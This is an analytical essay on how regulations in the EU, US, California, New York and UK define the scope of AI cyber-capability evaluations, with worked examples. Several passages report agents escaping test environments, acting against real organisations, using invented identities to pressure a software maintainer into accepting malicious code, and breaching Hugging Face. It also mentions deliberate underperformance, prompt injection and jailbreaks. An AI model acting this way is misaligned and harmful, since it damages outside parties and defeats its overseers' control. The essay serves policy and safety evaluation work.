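# Defining the required scope of AI cyber-capability evaluations in regulation

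## What a cyber-capability evaluation is and why its scope matters

A cyber-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out a cyberattack or help a person carry one out. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which can also write software and run commands when connected to a computer. AI companies, specialist testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations before a model is released. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in 2024 the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. By December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in.

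Governments have begun to ask for these tests. Any rule that does so needs a scope requirement, which sets what an evaluation must cover and the conditions under which the tester must run it. Without one, an hour of multiple-choice questions and a two-day simulated break-in would both satisfy the rule. A reader can't convert one kind of result into the other. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, treats published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as not directly comparable because the tasks, the software around the model and the definition of success differ between studies.

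### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could take over an entire simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". AISI divides the takeover into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next move.

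Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments these models read and write), which limited how long the model could reason and retry. AISI made ten attempts because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the ten and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval).

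AISI concluded from this that the model can on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained access to the network. The test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

The version of the model tested also matters. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six takeovers in ten attempts. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which is harder to attribute to luck because no model had finished that network before.

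### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. The evaluator gives the model written questions, often hundreds, and a program marks the answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes them as a way to measure the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge in areas such as cryptography, malware behaviour and defensive strategy. A model that knows about attacks may not be able to perform one, and the testing company Irregular lists only practical skills in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*.

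Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking-competition exercises, test practical skill. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) explains that each challenge hides a "flag", a unique string of characters, which the contestant must find and exploit a weakness to reach. Marking is objective because nobody can guess the string. AISI grades its exercises from "technical non-expert" (a data analyst, for example) up to expert. However, each exercise is small and self-contained, and Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the format represents defensive monitoring poorly. Many sets are also now too easy for strong models. OpenAI retired its internal set because models now solve too much of it for the score to be informative (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

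In vulnerability tasks, a model must find a flaw in real software or turn a known flaw into a working attack. Scoring rules vary widely. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws and gives no credit for partial progress, and ExploitBench, which gives credit for each intermediate stage. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model partly remembered old flaws from its training data. The company built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after that data ended.

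A cyber range, such as "The Last Ones", is a simulated network for testing attacks, in which the model must move between several connected machines. Irregular uses a related format called a scenario. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presents scenarios as the successor to single-task tests, which models had mostly mastered. Many ranges still have no defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active ones.

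Studies of people using the model measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. In the simplest design, one group attempts a task with the model's help while a similar group attempts it without. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) cites Meta's finding that its Llama 3.1 models posed little risk through the help they gave human attackers, but those models are more than two years old. No other kind of test can replace these studies, because a model that never completes an attack alone might still save a competent criminal weeks of work. Help Net Security notes that AISI's newest range test did not measure help to human attackers.

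### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For example, a gang that wants to encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom starts by learning who works there and which of the hospital's machines can be reached from the internet. It then gets into one machine by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into revealing a password. That machine probably holds nothing worth stealing, so the gang explores the network, obtains administrator privileges and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the records. It tries to avoid detection throughout and encrypts the files only at the end.

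Models perform unevenly across these stages, and the weak stage changes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) reports that a model solved 40 per cent of evasion exercises and 6.25 per cent of exploitation exercises. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on one set of exploitation tasks and 52 per cent on evasion, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The two evaluations used different exercises, so the results don't establish a trend, but they suggest that a drafter who requires tests of only the stage that seems to be the main obstacle will have to revise the rule fairly soon.

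Success at single stages is also a poor guide to success across the whole chain. A model that completes each of ten stages 90 per cent of the time, with no retries or alternative routes, completes all ten in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9^10). Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Single-task tests miss these failures, so they would seem to overestimate the operational risk. Irregular infers the opposite, that they underestimate it. This can also happen, because a model that fails at a stage in isolation may find a way around it on a real network.

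The point on the chain where a test begins also limits what its results can show. In AISI's test, the model starts inside "The Last Ones" and already has initial access, so the three takeovers are no evidence that it could carry out the hospital gang's first steps.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Rules often merge three questions that need separate tests: what the model can do when directed (capability), what it does unasked (tendency), and how well refusals, filters and monitoring keep would-be attackers from using the capability (safeguard effectiveness).

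In practice, these questions interfere with one another. A model that declines a task is scored as failing it, and a reader may mistake the refusal for inability. The effect can be large. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if refusals count as correct. The higher figure is an upper bound, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. Evaluators measuring capability therefore try to test a safeguards-off model, a version with refusals and misuse filters removed or disabled.

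AISI was doing roughly that in July 2026 when it accidentally obtained evidence about what models tend to do. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents (models acting over many steps on their own) left the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent that had not been told to deceive anyone tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press a human maintainer into approving it.

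It is uncertain how much this shows, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Still, a capability score for those runs would have recorded only whether the agent solved the exercise. The runs also did not test the developers' filters, because AISI had turned the filters off.

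Each question informs a different decision. Capability tests help determine whether a model needs protection at all, including protection against theft. Safeguard tests help determine whether the developer can open it to the public, and tests of its tendencies help determine whether it should be left running unattended, even inside the developer's own offices. A 99 per cent refusal rate is useful evidence about a company's safeguards, but it does not measure what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

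### One model with three results

Suppose a developer tests a model called Heron in three ways. Heron scores 55 per cent on 200 multiple-choice questions, below the pass mark of 70 per cent. It solves 20 of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and it gains full control of a simulated network of eight machines in two out of ten runs. A model can fail the questions and still succeed at some of the practical tasks because, when it misremembers a fact during a practical task, it can try a command, read the error message and try something else, which it can't do with multiple-choice questions.

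The developer could file any of these as "a cyber evaluation". The question set alone doesn't show that Heron knows too little to be dangerous. The exercises support a claim about single tasks, but what they show depends on whether the twenty Heron solved were the easiest or were spread across every level of difficulty. The network runs support the claim that Heron can sometimes carry an attack through to control of a small network, from the starting point and against the defences the tester chose.

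Averaging the three results would be a mistake, because a success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure shows only that it did not manage the task under those conditions. OpenAI likewise calls its own evaluations a lower bound on what its models can do. So the two successes outweigh the failed question set as evidence of whether Heron can take over any network at all. The developer could fairly reply that the eight-machine network may be so easy that success there predicts little about real companies, and sometimes that will be right. But this is a question of scope, and a drafter does better to settle it before the test, because otherwise each side can pick the result it likes afterwards.

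GPT-6 Astra is a real case with a similar spread of results. In three suites run by Irregular, it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, averaged 59 per cent on multi-stage scenarios, and reached 100 per cent in two of the three groups of single tasks. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place). OpenAI nonetheless placed Astra at "Critical", the level in its own safety framework for models that can, for instance, build working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help. It did so partly because of a different test, in which its internal experts set the model to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel in hardened configurations. Astra found unknown flaws in both and exploited them. An official who received only the results of Irregular's three suites could reasonably have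 placed Astra below Critical.

### The model as attacker and the model as target

So far, this section has covered the use of a model to attack other systems. The security of the AI system itself is a separate subject, although legal texts use similar words for both. Testers of that security check whether an outsider could steal the model or hijack it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. OpenAI reports Astra's resistance to one family of these injections as 99.79 per cent, up from 96.23 per cent, and describes how it encrypts saved copies of the model. This information is useful, but it doesn't show whether Astra can break into a hospital's computer systems.

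Testers' own terms don't clearly separate the two subjects. Irregular's testing platform groups AI capabilities and susceptibility to adversarial attacks together as "security evaluations". Some tests do belong partly to each subject. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, is an attack on the AI system, but the attacker may want to use the model's offensive ability, so it belongs with safeguard effectiveness. OpenAI also has an internal test in which the model attacks software resembling parts of the company's own systems. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets. The test measures offensive ability, and OpenAI uses it to decide which of its own defences to strengthen. If a rule requires only "cybersecurity testing of the model", the developer can submit only the prompt-injection figures.

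## What current laws and government programmes ask for

In the European Union's AI Act, Article 55 governs the most capable models. It mentions cybersecurity once, in a duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not explicitly require testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, so a regulator who wants that test has to derive it from a general duty to evaluate models.

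An official can check this article, or any other rule on cyber evaluations, against five questions: which harm the test must address, which attacker it must assume, what the model must attack, under which operator conditions the model must run (who or what directs it, with which tools, time, computing budget and safeguards), and which result is good enough for release (the pass line). None of the texts below publicly specifies all five. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but it leaves most of the answers to the developer.

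### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models.

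A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public safety or security. A wave of AI-run ransomware attacks would fit this definition. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, also mentions offensive cyber capabilities, but recitals guide how a law is read and don't create duties themselves. So the article covers cyberattacks by implication, and it doesn't address the other four questions.

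The phrase "adversarial testing" only partly defines what the evaluation must cover. AI companies often use it for attempts to make a model misbehave, such as jailbreaking, which tests the model's safeguards rather than the capability behind them. Adversarial testing is only one part of the required evaluation, so a developer that did nothing else would not meet the requirement, but the article doesn't describe the other parts.

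There is a decent case for keeping the article this general, because models change much faster than statutes. An article that named particular tests in 2024 would probably have named some that the best models now pass easily. The EU instead put the detail into a code of practice, with technical standards to follow. It amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus but left Article 55 unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

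### The legal status of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission calls the code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. The listed signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers cyber evaluations.

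Until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published, Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", which means that they can offer their adherence as evidence. Commentators sometimes write that following the Code also gives a developer a "presumption of conformity", under which the regulator must treat the developer as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Article 55(2) grants that presumption only for compliance with a harmonised standard, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its opening objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission could therefore accept that a company followed every measure in the Code and still find that its cyber evaluation fell short of Article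 55.

Signing is worth more in practice than this suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company adheres to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company keeps to it. Companies that don't adhere must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. So the Code still serves as a yardstick for companies that refuse to sign it or that withdraw, which signatories may do at any time.

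### What the Code requires of a cyber evaluation

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it believes about its own model. One of them is "cyber offence", which Appendix 1.4 defines as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact that offensive operations can achieve. Its four examples of how this might happen are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation (turning a flaw into a working attack), operational use and attack scaling.

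This definition covers two different dangers. A model might let an amateur carry out attacks that previously took a professional, or it might let a professional gang attack a hundred hospitals in the time it used to need for one. An evaluator would test for the first with an uplift study on people with little training, and for the second by measuring how much of an attack the model can run by itself and at what cost. Because the definition joins the two with "or", either would count as cyber offence, so a developer that tests for only one leaves part of the risk unassessed, though the text doesn't state this explicitly.

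In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces items that are the minimum required, but "e.g." has no such meaning. On a strict reading, attacks on critical systems are therefore a compulsory part of the subject, while exploit generation is only an example. A developer that tested only vulnerability discovery could argue that the other examples were optional. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could respond that the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

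#### The attacker and the target

The Code contains no attacker profile for capability tests. Measure 2.2 has each signatory write "appropriate" risk scenarios, so the company chooses the attacker its model will be tested against. The omission is odd because the Code does describe a type of attacker that signatories must consider when they protect the model from theft. This attacker is an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. The group owns substantial attack infrastructure but has no access to the target when it starts.

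The Code specifies almost nothing about the target used in an evaluation. Measure 3.2 lists acceptable kinds of evaluation, from question sets and benchmarks to simulations and human uplift studies. Signatories must use methods appropriate to the risk and include some open-ended testing, but they don't have to use any particular method on the list. The measure does not mention networks, defenders or live systems.

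#### The three quality criteria

Appendix 3.1 limits that freedom somewhat. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the glossary defines each.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show it by, for example, using a large enough sample or keeping test questions out of the training data. AISI's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" were enough to show that the model could take over the network, but far too few to establish how often it would do so. How many runs are enough therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim, and the Code does not specify a number.

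Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Developers can show this by having an independent party successfully repeat the test or by securely giving the AI Office the test materials. This criterion favours simulated targets, since a real company's network changes from week to week.

External validity matters most for scope. It requires results to be "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Under the glossary, a developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. A developer could exploit this by running its model against an undefended network of eight old machines, recording that real companies have defenders and newer software, and arguing that the record satisfies the criterion. The argument is weak, because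 calibration requires some idea of how much the differences affect the results, and documenting them doesn't provide that. But the developer could quote the glossary in support, and an official who disagreed would have to rely on the purpose of the rule.

#### Operator conditions

Appendix 3.2 is the most demanding part of the Code for cyber evaluations. It covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability the model has and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The techniques named include changing the computing budget, the scaffold and the tools, and training the model further for the task.

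At a minimum, testers must match both the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the developer's risk scenario and the model's expected use context, for example by giving the model equivalent tools.

If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, writes a scenario about a bored student with an ordinary subscription, the testers can match that attacker with a chat window and a weekend's work. If the scenario is about a ransomware gang, they need a good scaffold, a budget for many parallel attempts and possibly a version of Heron with extra training in hacking. The developer's choice of scenario therefore determines whether the same sentence in the Code leads to a trivial test or an expensive one.

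The developer has less freedom than this suggests. Signatories must "at least" match the attacker, on top of the general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation. Heron's developer must therefore probably make a serious effort even if it imagines only the student. It will still find the lower figure easier to defend, because it is fairly easy to establish how many tools and hours the student would have, while experts argue about what counts as "state of the art".

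The condition on use context leaves the developer less room for choice, because denying that its own product exists is harder than inventing a weak attacker. If the developer plans to sell Heron inside a programming tool that can run commands, the evaluators must test it with comparable access. They must also match the access that similar models have in existing products, if the developer knows about those products and can't exclude a similar use of Heron.

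Evaluators may also need a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which the Code requires companies to provide "as appropriate". The Code also sets rules on testers' qualifications and time. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test how well their safeguards withstand attack, to the extent that they rely on those safeguards to judge the risk acceptable. Unlike Article 55, the Code thus distinguishes a model's capabilities from the effectiveness of its safeguards.

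#### The pass line

Under Measure 4.1, each signatory must define its own "systemic risk tiers" for cyber offence, which are levels of capability at which it treats the risk as different in kind or degree. OpenAI's "Critical" level shows what such a tier can look like. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory must explain in advance which protections each tier would require and leave a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

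Reaching a tier doesn't by itself block a release. Companies also don't have to set their tiers at the same level, so Heron's two successes in ten runs could require new protections under one company's framework but not under another's. A regulator can object to a badly set tier, since the company must justify it, but the Code gives no figure to measure the tier against.

These requirements apply to the full assessment that signatories carry out before putting a model on the market. During development, signatories only need to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which don't have to meet the Appendix 3 standards. The Code also relaxes some duties for models that a company can show are similarly safe to an earlier one.

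### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026, a year after the article's duties began to apply. As the law firm Cooley points out, the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but kept that date for the AI Office's enforcement powers. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

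The Commission's power to evaluate models could make up for some of the vagueness in the article. If a company submits only a question set and the Commission finds the information insufficient, it can run a harder test of its choice. How often it could do so depends on its staff and equipment. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but a testing laboratory needs more than one adviser.

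So far the Commission has asked companies for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says the first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The next requests followed accidents during cyber-capability evaluations. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, its test on known software flaws, when an agent escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Agents then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. By October, the AI Office had asked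 OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

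Several outlets describe this as an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is also possible. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction. Virkkunen described questions about whether companies use outside testers, how they monitor models and what went wrong, but mentioned none about which attackers or targets the companies' cyber evaluations cover.

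#### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The incidents exposed a dispute about when the duties begin. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act applies to the incidents at all. A Commission official replied, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

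The text gives some support to both sides. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which favours the lawyers. But Article 55(1)(b) requires companies to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The two provisions are compatible if Article 55(1)(b) covers only the development of models that later reach the market. On that reading, the article would not cover a model that escapes and is then abandoned, which seems a strange result for a law about systemic risk. No court has to settle the point while the Commission is only requesting information.

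A duty tied to market release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. It may also not cover the weeks when testers run a model with its safeguards off, which is when some of the worst behaviour has occurred.

### The American testing programme

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the government instead writes the test and keeps it secret. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.

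The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The phrase could mean finding unknown flaws in software, taking over a network unaided or helping an amateur to do either. The classified benchmark presumably makes the meaning more specific, because its designers must decide what to measure. But developers can't learn that meaning from the order, and neither can foreign regulators who want to adopt it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Secrecy has one clear technical benefit, because a model can't have memorised a test that was never public, as OpenAI suspects Astra partly did with ExploitBench.

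Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold for a covered model, and they can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order sets no period for the test that decides whether a model is covered. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the framework.

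Nothing in the order stops a company from releasing a model that meets the threshold, and the order expressly rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Designation mainly affects who sees the model early, because the government and the developer can jointly select partners to receive it first. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the order treats a strong hacking model partly as a defensive resource. Only users face coercion under the order, which requires the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who break into computers with AI.

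The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. A White House official said they met the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The statement confirms that a procedure exists but does not include the benchmark's contents or the threshold.

### California and New York

American states have concentrated on making developers publish what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic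 risk". When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm, which none of the EU texts do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, which for cyber means that the model itself carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

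That last condition excludes many attacks. Suppose the gang from the previous section uses a model to write its malicious software and plan its route to the patient records, with its own members directing each step. Because people supervised the attack, it appears to fall outside the cyber part of the definition, however much damage it does. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without studying how much its model helps human hackers, although the law does count expert-level assistance to people for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The single-incident requirement can also exclude a lot of damage. A thousand attacks that each do $2 million of damage might not count, even though they do $2 billion in total.

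The law requires developers to follow the framework they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law contains no list of tests, no target and no common pass mark, so a company whose framework promises only a question set complies with it by running that question set. Supporters can reply that publication lets researchers, customers and journalists see how little the company promised, though this depends on readers knowing what a better evaluation would contain.

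The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that made it less demanding and brought it close to California's model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act has tighter deadlines than California's for reporting incidents, but it also leaves the content of cyber evaluations mainly to what developers choose to write in their frameworks.

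### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

No UK statute requires developers to have their models tested for cyber capability. AISI, part of the government's technology department, tests models that developers voluntarily give it access to, and it has no power to block a release.

Yet AISI's reports are more precise than any of the laws above on some of the five questions. AISI disclosed the number of steps in "The Last Ones", the model's starting point, the token budget and the absence of defenders. It also changes its tests without waiting for a legislature. It moved from beginner-level tasks to a hardened network in two years, during which the wording of Article 55 did not change.

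If AISI decides not to run a test, such as an uplift study, no rule lets anyone else demand it, whether a hospital trust or a member of parliament. The arrangement also depends on each developer continuing to find it worthwhile. A drafter can model a scope requirement on AISI's descriptions of its tests, but would have to add the obligation to run them.

### The texts compared

In the table, "silent" means the text contains no answer, "developer decides" means the text leaves the answer to the developer, and "not public" means the government may have an answer in its classified benchmark.

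| Text | Harm | Attacker | Target | Operator conditions | Pass line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk in general; cyber offence only by implication | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Developer decides, in its risk scenarios | Silent, apart from the general criterion of external validity | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the chosen attacker and the expected use | Developer decides, through its risk tiers |
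| US Executive Order 14409 | "Advanced cyber capabilities", undefined | Not public | Not public | Not public | Threshold not public; crossing it does not bar release |
| California SB 53 (New York's amended RAISE Act is close to it) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in loss, in a single incident | The model itself, without meaningful human oversight | Silent | Silent | Developer decides, in its published framework |
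| UK testing by agreement | No legal text; AISI decides | No legal text; AISI decides | No legal text; AISI decides for each test | No legal text; AISI decides for each test | None |

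## How vague requirements lead to checklist testing

Checklist testing satisfies the wording of a rule without showing whether the model is dangerous, and companies can do it in good faith. If a rule requires an "appropriate" evaluation, a company can run a quick set of questions or spend weeks testing the model on a simulated network. Either way, the official who reads the report may see little more than the name of a test, a score and a statement that the risk is acceptable.

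If the official can't tell which of these tests would have caught a dangerous model, the company that paid for the better one gets no credit for it. Its competitors notice, and more choose the cheap test for their next release. After a few releases the cheap test is the norm, and a company asked to justify it can truthfully say it follows common practice.

The definitions in the EU's Code of Practice partly include this last step. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, so the regulated companies collectively set the standard. A measure that follows best practice can count as "appropriate" if it is also suitable and necessary for its purpose.

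The Code is stricter about the evaluations themselves. They must be at least "state of the art", a level beyond best practice according to the glossary. A recital accepts a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. But the company still writes the risk scenario that the test has to match.

Common practice can also spread to countries where the Code has no legal force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may indicate the norms shaping global expectations. Templates could speed this up. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a safety framework template based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blank sections. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code or reflect what METR considers a good framework, but a company in a hurry could still adopt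 the sample wording.

### A worked example with invented figures

In an invented example, 100 models come up for release in one year, and ten of them are dangerous. The regulator accepts either of two tests. The cheap test costs €20,000 and detects a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. The costly test costs €1 million and detects one 90 per cent of the time. Neither test flags harmless models.

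| Tests used | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models passed | Dangerous share of all passed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the costly test | 9 | 1 | 1 in 91 (1.1%) |
| Half use each, with the dangerous models split evenly | 6 | 4 | 4 in 94 (4.3%) |
| Everyone uses the cheap test | 3 | 7 | 7 in 97 (7.2%) |

Before any testing, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 10 per cent. Passing the costly test lowers it to about 1 per cent, but passing the cheap one lowers it only to about 7 per cent. A regulator who sees only the word "passed" can't tell which test the model took.

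An even split is also optimistic, because a developer that suspects a problem has a reason besides price to choose the cheap test. A dangerous model is seven times as likely to pass it (70 per cent, against 10 per cent for the costly test). If all ten dangerous models took the cheap test, seven would pass, even if the other ninety developers all paid for the costly one.

Repeating the cheap test may not help, because a test tends to miss dangerous models for the same reason every time. A question set, for example, will not measure practical skill however often it is run. If each run instead had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model, seven runs would catch about 92 per cent of them (1 − 0.7^7).

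The example assumes that companies care only about satisfying the regulator, which isn't always true. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" partly because of an expert test that no law required. A company may also want a good test because it fears releasing something dangerous or because its government customers ask hard questions.

The Code requires companies to send the AI Office all relevant results, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could learn from these samples that the model kept refusing or that a formatting error spoiled its answers. The samples are less useful for judging whether a harder test would have found more.

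### Evidence from payment-card security

Nobody can measure such detection rates directly for AI tests, because there is no agreed set of dangerous models to run the tests on. Researchers did something similar for payment-card security by building an online shop with known flaws and paying companies to inspect it.

The large card brands require every business that handles card data to meet a common security standard. Each quarter, an online shop must fill in a questionnaire about its own security and pass a remote scan by an outside company. Only businesses with more than a million card transactions a year need an on-site audit. The system has failed several times. In 2013 the American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards despite being certified as compliant.

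For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) planted 35 types of flaw in a test shop, 29 of which a remote scanner should be able to check. They ordered scans from six services, four of them on the card industry's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws that the service required them to fix, then had the shop scanned again until it was certified.

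| Scanner | Price | Approved | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment and produced the same result for a sixth of the price, while the $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. A bank that received these certificates could not easily have told that one shop had seven flaws left and another had 25.

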